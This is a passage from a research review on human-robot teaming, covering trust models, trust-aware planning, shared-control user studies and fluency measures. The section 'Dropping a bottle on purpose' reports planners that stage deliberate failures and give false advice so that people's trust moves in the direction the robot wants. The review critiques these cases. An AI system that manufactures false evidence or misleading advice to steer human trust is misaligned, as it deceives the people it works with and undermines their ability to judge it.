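If a robot is to respond to a person's trust, it needs an estimate of it, and it cannot keep stopping work to hand out a questionnaire. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate trust from the robot's record of successes and failures. They represent it as a Beta distribution, a spread of probability over the values from 0 to 1. Its average is the predicted trust:

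trust = s / (s + f)

Each success adds a fixed amount to s, and each failure adds a fixed amount to f. The amounts differ from person to person, but for most people a failure counts for more.

Suppose s and f both start at 1, so trust starts at 0.50. A success adds 1 to s, and a failure adds 3 to f. These weights are made up for the example.

| Event | s | f | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
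| Five successes | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| One failure | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Eighteen more successes | 24 | 4 | 0.86 |

If a robot fails once after five successes, another five are not enough to restore the lost trust. If the failure comes after fifty successes instead, trust falls only from 0.98 to 0.93, but the robot then needs 153 more successes to regain its earlier level.

In the long run, trust settles at a level set by the robot's reliability r and the two weights, w_s for a success and w_f for a failure:

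long-run trust = r w_s / (r w_s + (1 − r) w_f)

With the weights above, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. If that means expecting success three times in four, a person who weighs failures this heavily will undertrust the robot however long they work together. But a rating on a scale is not a probability, so 0.75 may not mean that.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers fitted the model to each person using that person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the data from the other 38 people. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for simplified versions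 of two older models. When the model received a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085, so it reduces the need to ask people about their trust but does not remove it.

The model also fits some people badly. Most participants behaved roughly as it predicts, but some people's trust swung up and down. Others, whom Guo and Yang call disbelievers, reported very low trust almost throughout. A robot that assumed its successes were raising the disbelievers' trust would keep overestimating it.

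The order of successes and failures does not affect the model's final trust estimate. Five successes and a failure give 0.60 whether the failure comes first or last. But Lee and See report evidence that machines that start out unreliable and then improve earn less trust than the model predicts, perhaps because people stop using them and miss the improvement. The model also assumes that the person learns at once whether the robot succeeded, but someone at the counter who no longer checks the cups will not count the fifty-first as a failure.

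### Planning around a person's trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a robot a way to act on its estimate of a person's trust. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which some shared-control systems use to infer a person's goal, and made trust the hidden variable. The robot updates its belief about the person's trust from what happens, including whether they step in, and chooses actions for their effect on both trust and the task.

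Their task was to clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot arm moved towards an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. If the person stepped in, the team scored nothing. Otherwise, it scored as follows:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 |

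These scores determine how much trust each object requires. If p is the probability that the robot succeeds with the glass, letting it try is worthwhile only if 3p − 9(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed 0.75. For the can, it must exceed 0.67. A bottle requires no trust, since a failed attempt carries no penalty.

Suppose someone's trust follows the running count above, and they treat it as the robot's chance of success. When their trust is 0.50, they will take the wine glass themselves. If the robot first clears the three bottles, their trust will rise to 0.80, and they will leave the glass to the robot.

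Chen and colleagues' software worked out this order itself, using models of trust and intervention that they had fitted to data from 222 people. They compared the robot running this software with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. In an online test, 201 people watched videos of the arm and stepped in to save the glass 31% less often when the robot started with the bottles. In a test with 20 people and a real arm, they stepped in 71% less often.

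The robot never failed in these tests, so the people who stepped in never needed to. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed rule of taking the easy objects first, which might have worked as well as estimating trust. Average trust changed in much the same way with both robots. They suggest that this is because an early success with the glass raises trust more than a late one.

The strategy works because people generalise from bottles to glasses, an example of the low functional specificity that Lee and See warn about. This generalisation is correct only if the robot handles both equally well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model uses a single trust value for everything the robot does.

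Later models extend the approach. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies it to a robot's movements through a workspace where the person may take over. *TIP* (2023) covers teams of several people and several robots and borrows from online reputation systems, where buyers use other buyers' experience to judge a seller they have never dealt with.

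### Dropping a bottle on purpose

Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that drops the wine glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try would score −7.8 on average. In the illustrative count, a person with trust of 0.86 would let it try, but if the robot first drops a bottle, their trust falls to 0.60 and they pick up the glass themselves. The robot gives up at most one point by dropping the bottle.

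When the researchers allowed their robot to fail deliberately, the software planned for it to reach for the can first, to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person lets it continue, the robot fails with the bottles on purpose and then goes for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.36, while a plan that maximised trust scored −1.65. Nobody tested the deliberate failures on people.

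Dropping a bottle on purpose could be called help, because the robot and the person share a goal and the person ends up with a more accurate view of the robot's chances with the glass. But the robot produces false evidence to do this, so the person now underestimates it with bottles. The model also assumes that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. Once they learn that it drops things on purpose, they can no longer tell what a dropped bottle means, and they may mistake the next real failure for a trick.

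Chen and colleagues resorted to staged failures because their arm cannot speak. In their model, it also has to attempt every object, so it cannot leave the glass alone. Few real robots have both limits. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes spoken, visual, audible or physical cues to reduce excessive trust or rebuild trust that is too low. A red light as the arm approaches the glass would give the same warning without deceiving the person.

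A robot can also learn to mislead without anyone giving it the option to fail. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scouts buildings and advises its human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. They assumed that people who distrust the robot tend to do the opposite of what it recommends. At a trust level of 0.2, for example, the person has an 80% chance of doing the opposite. A robot that optimizes only for the mission and is almost sure of a threat will therefore advise against the gear, because the person is then more likely to wear it. When the threat turns out to be real, the false advice looks like a mistake, so trust falls further and the person becomes even more likely to do the opposite next time.

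Guo and colleagues corrected this by giving the robot an extra reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the start of the mission. In their simulation, trust rises only when the advice proves right, so the extra reward in effect encourages good advice. A real robot might earn the same reward by being charming. The robot's reason for giving false advice also depended on the rule the researchers had written for how the simulated people behaved. When they assumed instead that distrustful people ignore the robot and use their own judgement, the robot no longer had a reason to give false advice.

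A robot can take advantage of people's trust without harming them. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) start from the idea behind legible motion, that people infer a robot's objective by assuming it acts efficiently. A robot can exploit this assumption, as a robot arm does when it curves outwards to show its goal. In their user study, a robot that exploited the assumption communicated more through its actions, and people became more involved.

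These cases suggest judging a robot's behavior by whether people would respond the same way if they knew the reason for it. This is a better test than whether the behavior influences trust, since every robot influences trust by working well or badly. Clearing the bottles first and a curved reach would probably pass, but the staged failure and the false advice would not. *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) adds that when a robot deceives someone, the deception comes from its design and programming, and that a person who trusts a robot's good intentions is trusting the people behind it. On this view, a company that sells an arm programmed to drop bottles is itself misleading the customer.

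### Enough trust for the job

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for sufficient trust, which they call "trust satisficing", rather than focusing on how to repair trust after a failure, as much research on trust in robots does. They argue that the trust a team needs changes during a job, even when nothing has gone wrong. A rescue worker may be happy to let a robot search a building alone. But if the robot finds an injured civilian and has to choose between helping and continuing the search, the same level of trust may no longer be enough.

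A team in this position can raise trust, reduce it if the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, or give people more control so that the task requires less trust. In the building, the robot would do the last of these by passing the decision to a person. In the wine glass example, where the penalty for a broken glass is 9, the person needs to be more than 75% sure of the robot. If they could guide the grasp and catch most slips, reducing the penalty for a failure to 3, they would need to be only more than 50% sure. This option is attractive because it doesn't require changing anyone's opinion of the robot, so it raises little concern about manipulation.

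However, more human control takes up more attention, and a rescue worker may have none to spare. The team also has to know how much trust is enough and how much there is. Webb and Hunt suggest a survey before the mission and indirect signs during it, such as eye movements or how closely a person and a robot synchronise their movements. In an emergency, strangers may have to work with an unfamiliar robot without having taken a survey, and they may trust it only because they trust the fire service that brought it. The proposal is an outline, and nobody has yet shown that a team using all of it performs better. "Enough" is also an ambiguous target, because people can trust a robot enough to carry on and still trust it more than they should.

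### The simulated robot that failed most and earned the most trust

In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams of two to ten people and robots. Each robot has fixed levels of reliability, warmth and openness about how it works. Each person's trust rises after successes and falls after failures, and communication can restore some of the lost trust.

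In the scenario with an unreliable robot, the team completed only 33.4% of its tasks, yet trust was 73.2, the highest of any scenario. A scenario about recovering trust had the lowest trust, at 38.2, and the highest productivity. Kalluri concludes that designers should measure the gap between trust and ability, because trust alone is a poor indicator of how well a team is doing.

That advice is sound, but the figure of 73.2 is poor evidence for it. For a robot with that success rate, the running count would give a long-run trust of 0.14 with the illustrative weights and only 0.33 even with equal weights. Two plausible-looking sets of rules therefore lead to opposite predictions about the same robot.

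Kalluri compared the simulation with a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which pools many experiments. The simulation ranked the influences on trust in roughly the right order, but only four of the eight had effect sizes within the expected range. According to Kalluri, failures in the meta-analysis affected trust about 1.5 times as much as successes. In the simulation, the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55, so failures lowered trust less than successes raised it. Kalluri interprets this as a finding about what happens when people keep repairing trust. It could equally mean that the simulated people forgive too easily, in which case the same error explains their high trust in the failing robot.

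The simulation shows that, under its rules, high trust and poor performance can occur together if communication restores trust quickly enough. It also lets researchers try thousands of combinations that would be too slow or too dangerous to try with people. But it can't show that people follow those rules or how often such overtrust occurs, and matching known results on some measures doesn't validate its predictions on others. To test the prediction about the unreliable robot, researchers would need people to work with a real one that fails two times out of three and explains itself each time.

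## Experiments on shared control: performance, effort and the wish to stay in charge

Most models of shared control are designed to get the robot to the goal quickly with little effort from the person at the joystick. In most experiments, the help makes people faster or saves them effort. Surprisingly, several experiments have also shown that people do not always prefer the system that makes them faster.

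### Faster grasps, lukewarm users

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation, which helps with every likely goal at once, and blending, which helps only with the most likely one. Ten people, nine of them men and all with some experience of robotics, steered a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. One joystick moved the hand across the table, another raised and lowered it, and a button closed the fingers. Everyone used both systems, knowing them only as "method1" and "method2". With each system, they picked up every object once for practice and once in a recorded trial.

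People finished faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation than with blending. If the two systems were equally fast, a time difference that large would turn up about six times in a thousand. In the survey, people recognised that they were quicker with hindsight optimisation, but they still preferred blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), with 4 as neutral. Asked separately how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1.

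Neither of those last two differences was statistically significant, so the study does not show that people prefer blending. It also shows no sign of the preference for speed that Javdani and colleagues predicted. If the true preference for blending were as strong as the average of 2.9 suggests, a study would need about 22 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Hindsight optimisation also began helping earlier. It moved the arm from the start, while this version of blending did nothing until the hand came within a set distance of an object. Some of the people who favoured blending may just have liked being left alone early in the reach.

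The wait was much longer in a later experiment by the same group, on a feeding task. The predict-then-act method, which gives no help until one goal is likely enough, took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold and helped only 31% of the time. Hindsight optimisation has no threshold, and people reached their goals faster with it and used the joystick less. The experiment therefore largely compared early help with late help. A lower threshold would have shortened the wait but led to more wrong guesses, and it might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

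### Three weeks with an assistive arm

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robotic arm to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves. They took part for one to two hours a week over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group commanded each movement and turn of the gripper. The other clicked on an object in a camera picture and the arm went to get it, which is closer to supervisory control than to shared control.

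The automatic group worked faster and gave fewer commands than the manual group. On a questionnaire about the device's effect on their lives, scored from −3 to +3, the automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. These scores are weak evidence that users want to keep control, though later papers cite the work for that claim. The gap is small, the groups were tiny, and nobody tried both modes. The automatic group even scored higher on the self-esteem part of the questionnaire. The scores do suggest that a large reduction in effort brought no visible gain in satisfaction. The exit interviews are stronger evidence, because people said that they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also that they liked being in charge in the manual mode.

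Kim and colleagues also found that people in the automatic group who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.9), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.3). They concluded that people forgive their own poor performance more readily than a machine's. That is plausible, but in groups this small, one or two unhappy people can produce a correlation of −0.9.

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same study. By the end of the three weeks, the two groups took about the same time. The manual users had learned to work faster and with fewer commands, while the automatic users had mainly become more consistent. If the experiment had stopped after the first session, it would probably have shown a clear speed advantage for automation.

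### Letting people set the level of help

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people adjust the robot's help. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, steered a robot arm to grasp a mug or a box and, in another task, to dip a spoon into one of two bowls. They first tried direct control and three preset levels of help. Then they spent about ten minutes asking for "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied. An operator carried out each request by changing three numbers in the blending rule: the confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which it stops growing, and its maximum.

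Each person did this once for each task, which gave 34 final settings. With seven of these settings, people were clearly slower than with the strongest preset. With 14, they had to switch the joystick between sets of movements more often. They had all tried the strongest preset, so they knew what help they were turning down. Some people do give up performance to keep control, though in most cases here they were not clearly slower.

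In the second task, the uninjured participants reduced the robot's help, even though this made them slower, while the four participants with spinal cord injuries increased it. That group is too small to settle anything, but the result should worry designers who test assistive robots on uninjured volunteers, because following those volunteers' preferences here would have meant reducing the help for people who wanted more.

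Gopinath and colleagues also found that the injured participants were significantly slower than the others under direct control and under the weakest and strongest presets, but not with their own settings. They call the two groups' performance with those settings equivalent, but a comparison with four people could easily miss a real difference. The data show only that the injured participants were no longer clearly slower.

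### Why turn down useful help?

One explanation is a loss of agency, the sense of making things happen oneself. In the grasping study, people felt more in control with blending than with hindsight optimisation, but rated the two systems more similarly on whether "the robot did what I wanted". Some people apparently missed having control even when the arm went where they would have sent it. One participant admitted being a little faster with hindsight optimisation but disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own.

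Another participant complained that the arm did unexpected things. The joystick recordings fit that complaint. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's help, presumably because the arm was taking a route they would not have chosen. Some who preferred hindsight optimisation let the arm move mostly on its own and touched the stick only to correct it.

These two explanations are hard to separate, since a robot arm that surprises its user also takes away control, but they call for different remedies. If surprise is the problem, the robot can help as much as before if it makes its intentions clear. If people want to steer for themselves, clearer intentions won't satisfy them, and the robot has to help less or wait for a request.

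*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) offers some support for the first remedy. Twenty-five people tried direct control, assistance without feedback about what the robot had inferred, and assistance with visual or audio feedback. In each task, shelving and sorting, only three people preferred an option without feedback. More than one version gave feedback, so those versions would have received many of the votes even if people had chosen at random. Still, assistance without feedback was about as unpopular as direct control.

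Lack of practice may also matter. One participant in the grasping study disliked hindsight optimisation at first, then came to prefer it slightly and expected to like it more with experience. In the three-week study, however, the people steering by hand gained the most speed from practice.

### Assistance that shows its guess

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the surprise without adding a screen or a speaker. In their method, legible shared autonomy, the robot's assisting motion shows which goal it has inferred. The weight λ sets the priority given to clear movement over direct movement. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot carries on alone.

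In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway there, the program paused so they could report whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They rated the system in separate trials.

| | Ordinary help (λ = 0) | Medium clarity (λ = 5) | High clarity (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
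| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary help, people identified the robot's guess only slightly more often than chance. With medium clarity, they rarely got it wrong. High clarity was not significantly better than medium on either question, though at 96% there was little room to improve. It also did not reduce joystick effort any further, and some people found it too assertive, so designers can probably use a moderate setting.

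Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with ordinary help and five times with legible help. The legible help cut joystick input by about a quarter and raised ratings of intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, but made each reach slightly slower.

The arm study shows that people pushed less, but not why, because the researchers did not stop the real arm to ask what people thought it had inferred. Stopping it would have interrupted the task and might have been unsafe. People could have eased off because the arm had clearly inferred what they wanted or because they thought it would keep to its own path anyway, and the readings would be the same. A question about feeling in control might have distinguished these explanations, but participants rated only intuitiveness and collaboration. Those two ratings rose and fell almost in step.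 Liu and colleagues conclude that understanding the robot drives good collaboration, but people may have given high marks on both scales to a system they liked.

Legible motion can also help most when two objects are side by side, because the direct route already reveals the goal when they are far apart.

### Help from vision-language-action models

Zhou and colleagues tested assistance from a vision-language-action model on 14 able-bodied people, 13 of whom also used a real robot arm. The study compared direct control with the three rules for combining commands: takeover, equal blending and agreement-based blending. The tasks with the real arm were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup, and knocking an object over ended the attempt. Participants watched through a webcam and did not know which method was active.

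| Method on the real arm | Success rate | Time under human control | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 0% | not ranked |
| Direct control | 34.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 44% | 6 |
| Equal blending | 64.3% | 45% | 4 |
| Agreement-based blending | 67.2% | 43% | 3 |

The model and the person each failed most of the time alone but usually succeeded together. Nobody ranked direct control first, which seems to contradict the older studies, but takeover, the most popular method here, is the one that gives people full authority the moment they want it. In the simulated tasks, agreement-based blending got seven of the 14 first-place votes and takeover got six. Both let the person overrule the model, unlike equal blending. With so few voters, it is only a reasonable guess that people may be happy to let a robot do more than half of the work if they can stop it immediately.

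The size of the benefit depends on how hard the task is without help. The webcam view made direct control difficult. In a separate test on three other tasks, an expert user in the same room as the arm succeeded every time with direct control, but equal blending failed in a fifth of the attempts to close a drawer.

Zhou and colleagues also tested one man with quadriplegia in his own home, where he operated large joysticks with his remaining shoulder movement. On the real arm, assistance reduced his time by 15.5% without changing his success rate, but he found every form of assistance more demanding than direct control, which he ranked first. In simulation, two of the three methods reduced his workload, but he still ranked direct control first. He was a very experienced robot operator and had received no training with the assistance. The injured participants in the study by Gopinath and colleagues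 wanted more help, so disability alone is a poor predictor of what someone will choose, and skill with the controls may matter just as much.

A single question about satisfaction can miss these conflicts. Users rated Assistron, the system built by Song and colleagues, as quicker, easier and less work than a plain joystick, and were more willing to use it again. But they trusted it less and rated it lower on doing what they wanted. People will apparently accept a system they trust less if it saves them enough effort.

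### Signals from the body

In 23 of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, the person's input came from physiological signals, such as brain activity. These interfaces suit people who cannot use a joystick.

Robots can also use such signals to time their help. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had people work with two robot arms while software estimated their mood from heart signals, arm movements and video of the face. If the software judged someone frustrated, tired, stressed or sad for one continuous second, it took over one arm and left the other to the person. The help continued until the task ended or something stopped it, even if the person's mood improved.

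Among the study's 30 participants, this kind of help increased "productive" (focused or happy) states by up to 39.7% compared with manual control. Task performance was similar, and Liang and colleagues report no loss of agency, but a study of this size could easily miss a small loss. Using frustration to trigger help is also risky, because some people find the help itself frustrating.

### Ten people for an hour

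The median in Hagenow and colleagues' survey was ten participants, so these studies are not unusually small. The 41 papers with fewer than two participants typically had no user study or had the researchers demonstrate the system themselves. The survey covers two journals and one large conference in general robotics. It leaves out the main conference on human–robot interaction, where larger user studies may be more common, so the median for the whole field could be higher.

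A study in which ten people each try two systems has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them if the average difference is as large as its standard deviation across people. Good assistance often changes task times and joystick input by that much. Preferences vary more, since some people love a system that others hate. This may be part of the reason the literature has firm results on speed and unclear ones on what people want.

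Who takes part also matters. The 16 people who tested a learned assistant in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) were all male students aged 20 to 30. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested shared control with 24 people who had limited movement in their arms, using three input devices and a realistic everyday task. After a bad grasp, someone who depends on a robot arm may have to wait for a carer, while an able-bodied volunteer can pick up the cup by hand. That dependence could make people either more grateful for the help or more anxious to control it.

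Most of the experiments in the survey lasted less than an hour. Over months, people may get used to a robot arm that startled them on the first day, or lose the skill to steer it when the software fails. Someone with a degenerative disease may need more help each year, while someone recovering from an injury may need less. Hagenow and colleagues add that people might change what they want to suit the machine. For example, if a robot makes good coffee and terrible tea, its owner may drink more coffee. A laboratory study cannot detect this kind of change if the researchers choose the goal.

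## Experiments on prediction and timing: when human and robot actions mesh

When a person and a robot each do their own part of a job, predicting each other well should let them start sooner, wait less and stay out of each other's way. Researchers call this fluency. They measure it by timing the work and with questionnaires, and the two methods often give different results.

### Fetching the tool early

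Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, built a simulated factory in which a person and a robot assemble carts. The person carries parts to a workbench, and the robot fetches the right tool and joins them. A reactive version of the robot chose a tool only after seeing the parts on the bench. Another version counted how often each tool had come next at each stage. It used these counts to compare the expected time if it waited with the expected time if it fetched the most likely tool at once.

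This robot acts on a partner's habit sooner when the partner is more consistent. When a simulated partner always brought the cart's body after its floor, the robot waited for the first four rounds and then began fetching the welder early. When the partner brought the body only 70% of the time, the robot waited for 12 rounds.

Thirty-two people from MIT built ten carts each with one of the two robots, and 27 of them provided usable timings.

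| | Reactive robot | Anticipatory robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Contributed to the fluency of the interaction", out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Seemed committed to the team's success, out of 7 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Share of time when both were moving | 23% | 32% |
| Delay between the person putting parts down and the robot using the tool, per cart | 14.6 s | 10.4 s |

All four differences were statistically significant, as was the difference in people's best times, but the difference in their average times was not. Many people who worked with the reactive robot complained, unprompted, that it failed to predict them. One said it seemed "more like an assembly tool than a team member".

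The average times were probably worse because people kept changing what they did. Some noticed that the robot's behaviour had changed and tried different building orders to find out how it worked, which slowed its learning. The screen also showed a record time that only a well-practised team could reach, which made people doubt their own methods. With an experienced partner who kept to one order, the anticipatory robot cut the time per cart from about 27 seconds to 22. Klein and colleagues had warned that a machine's adaptations might confuse its partner, and here the confusion seems to have cancelled much of the time saved.

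### What to time

Hoffman and Breazeal proposed three timing measures after seeing their results, and Hoffman later added a fourth. Concurrent motion is the share of time when both partners are moving. Human idle time and robot idle time are the shares of time each spends waiting. Functional delay is the gap between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next, and it is negative when the second partner starts before the first has finished.

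These measures can improve while the team gets worse. Suppose the arm at the tea counter takes 10 seconds to fetch a cup, and the person recognises the cup after 4 seconds and then spends 10 seconds gathering the ingredients. Now suppose a slower arm takes 20 seconds, but the person still recognises the cup after 4.

| | Faster arm | Slower arm |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill the order | 14 s | 20 s |
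| Concurrent motion | 43% | 50% |
| Robot idle time | 29% | 0% |
| Functional delay | −6 s | −16 s |
| Human idle time | 29% | 50% |

The slower arm scores better on three of the four measures, yet the order takes six seconds longer. Only human idle time gets worse.

Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, recount how Hoffman tested whether these measures match what people mean by fluency. He had people watch videos of a simulated team and rate its fluency. Human idle time and functional delay tracked the ratings, while concurrent motion and robot idle time did not. Oddly, viewers rated the team as more fluent when the person waited more. Hoffman guessed that they saw the wait as a welcome rest.

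Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot arm. They made five sets of three videos, varied the timing within each set, and asked about fifty people per set to rate eight statements. In 33 of the 40 comparisons, the evidence favoured no difference between the videos. Only one comparison gave strong evidence of a difference. Viewers thought the team worked more fluently when both partners were active at the same time for 49% of the task than for 28%. Such joint activity was one of the measures that had failed in Hoffman's test. The earlier link with human idle time did not reappear.

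The videos may have been too similar to reveal much. In the set about human idle time, for example, the person was idle at least 73% of the time in every video. Viewers may also miss a delay that the person waiting would notice, such as standing still at the counter for six seconds, because they may be looking at the robot. For now, timing measures, including how long the job took, and ratings from the people who did the work cannot replace each other.

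### Three ways to reach for a cup

Dragan and colleagues used both kinds of measure at their tea counter. They compared functional motion with predictable motion, which is direct, and legible motion, which is curved. Their 18 participants came from the local community, and only five had a technical background. Each participant filled four orders with each type of motion. They knew the types only as three "programs".

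The third order was the main test because the robot had already fetched the two front cups, and the two at the back stood close together and far from its arm. The researchers measured coordination time from the arm's first movement until the person named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients.

Legible motion cut coordination time by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with it. Functional motion was by far the slowest. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory predicts.

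The time to finish the third order shrank less. Fifteen of the 18 people were faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference in average time was not statistically significant. Some people recognised the cup early, then slowed down to look back and check. If the two motions were equally fast, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur less than 1% of the time. So legible motion probably saves a little time on the whole order.

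Concurrent motion was a useless measure here because the robot always finished after the person. It only recorded how long the person spent gathering ingredients, so slower people got higher scores.

The comparison is harsher on functional motion than it looks, because the planner's random sampling produces a different path each time and the researchers picked the least legible from a small set. The experiment therefore shows how much harm such a planner can do when it produces a misleading path, but not how often it produces one. Participants minded the confusion more than the danger. Most were comfortable working while the arm twisted about, but several thought it was searching for a cup or playing a trick on them, and one called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up.

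### Liking a motion and expecting it

Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible motion. On the questionnaires, they rated functional motion lowest for fluency, trust and comfort, but the differences between legible and predictable motion were not significant.

Surprisingly, people tended to rate the legible motion as a better match for their expectations than the direct one, even though the robot had used direct motion in the practice round. Some called the legible motion natural or efficient, and some said, wrongly, that the direct path had started towards the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues conclude that once a motion has helped people coordinate, they rationalise it as what they would have expected.

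They support this with a correlation of 0.91 between ratings of legibility and predictability. That figure covers all three motions, so part of the correlation comes from the functional motion, which scored badly on both. The follow-up study is better evidence. Sixteen people online, who had no ingredients to fetch, thought about how the robot would move and then watched both motions. About 70% of the time, they chose the direct one as closer to their expectation. But they also watched on a screen instead of standing beside the arm, so the missing task is not the only possible cause.

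A questionnaire given after a task may not reveal what people expected before it. Designers who want to know whether a robot's motion will startle newcomers have to ask them before they work with the robot.

### Does exaggeration always help?

*Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, partially repeated the experiment with 18 students, who emptied cups into bins with a robot. The student chose a cup first, and the robot had to take one from the other side. The robot then chose a bin, and the student had to pour into the same one. The robot moved either directly or legibly. It also either predicted the student's choice from their hand movement or waited until a cup had left the table.

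Legible motion again raised ratings, this time of fluency and of the robot's contribution and ability, but people did not recognise the bin significantly sooner. Predicting the student's choice brought no significant improvement either, even though Chang and colleagues had excluded the trials in which the prediction system failed. Many students timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's instead of trying to be quick, which would count as wasted time in a measure of speed. They apparently did this because pouring together felt like collaboration.

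Participants gave legible motion higher ratings in two experiments with real robots, but the large reduction in recognition time has not been replicated as clearly.

Other results go the opposite way. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) began by asking 14 volunteers to reach for one of two bottles, both normally and so that an observer could tell which one they wanted, in either order. When trying to be clear, people took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, opened their hands earlier in the reach and often changed their grip. Few curved their path noticeably, and those who did mostly did so when one bottle partly blocked the other.

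The team then gave these cues to a simulated arm and showed 96 videos of it to 30 people, who stopped each video as soon as they could guess the target. The score was the fraction of the video that had played, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 with no cues and 0.63 with an exaggerated path alone, the worst result of any combination. Adding a change of grip to the exaggerated path lowered the average to 0.49, and all four cues together gave the best score, 0.44.

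This shows that a curved path is not automatically clear, but it does not refute the tea-counter result. The exaggerated path came from one volunteer's movements, not from software that searches for the clearest path, and viewers saw it from a single angle on a flat screen. Kebüde and colleagues also describe earlier work in which straight motion conveyed intent better than curved motion. Christopher Bodden and colleagues (2016) found that simple and straight motions could match legible motion, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

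The legibility formula that Dragan uses can also give the less legible path a higher score. In a test by Wallkotter and colleagues, 102 people watched the first half of two movements by a simulated arm, each from one of three angles. The formula scored the straight movement higher, but people guessed the goal better from the other one. The test compared only two movements, so it can't measure how often the formula fails.

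### Keeping out of each other's way

A robot can also use prediction to choose a path that leaves the person room to work. Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah (2015) tested this in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*. People placed screws on a table while an industrial arm moved among the same positions, simulating the application of sealant. In one condition the arm took the shortest path, and in the other it planned a path around the space where it predicted the person would be.

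With the human-aware arm, people finished 5.57% faster, and the person and robot moved at the same time 19.9% more. The person's idle time fell by only 2.96%, but the robot's fell by 17.3%, presumably because it had to stop for the person less often. The distance between them was 15.1% greater, and people felt safer and were more satisfied with the robot as a teammate.

A longer path therefore made the job quicker, and a planner that considers only the arm would not choose it. The increase in concurrent motion agrees with what Hoffman and Breazeal found, though their robot fetched tools early and this one moved out of the way. Anticipation has thus helped with two different methods, in simulation and with a real arm. But the screw task had a set order, so the robot could predict unusually well where the person would go next. In a kitchen, a robot that predicted wrongly might take a detour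 into the person's path.

### Swapping roles and changing minds

Human teams sometimes train by doing each other's jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried this with 36 people and a robot in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*. The task was to place screws and drill them in, and people preferred different orders. In the cross-training group, each person practised with the robot in a simulation, and the two repeatedly swapped roles. When the person played the robot's part, the robot learned what the person wanted from it. When they swapped back, it learned what the person was likely to do. The comparison group trained the robot by rewarding its actions, a standard method in machine learning.

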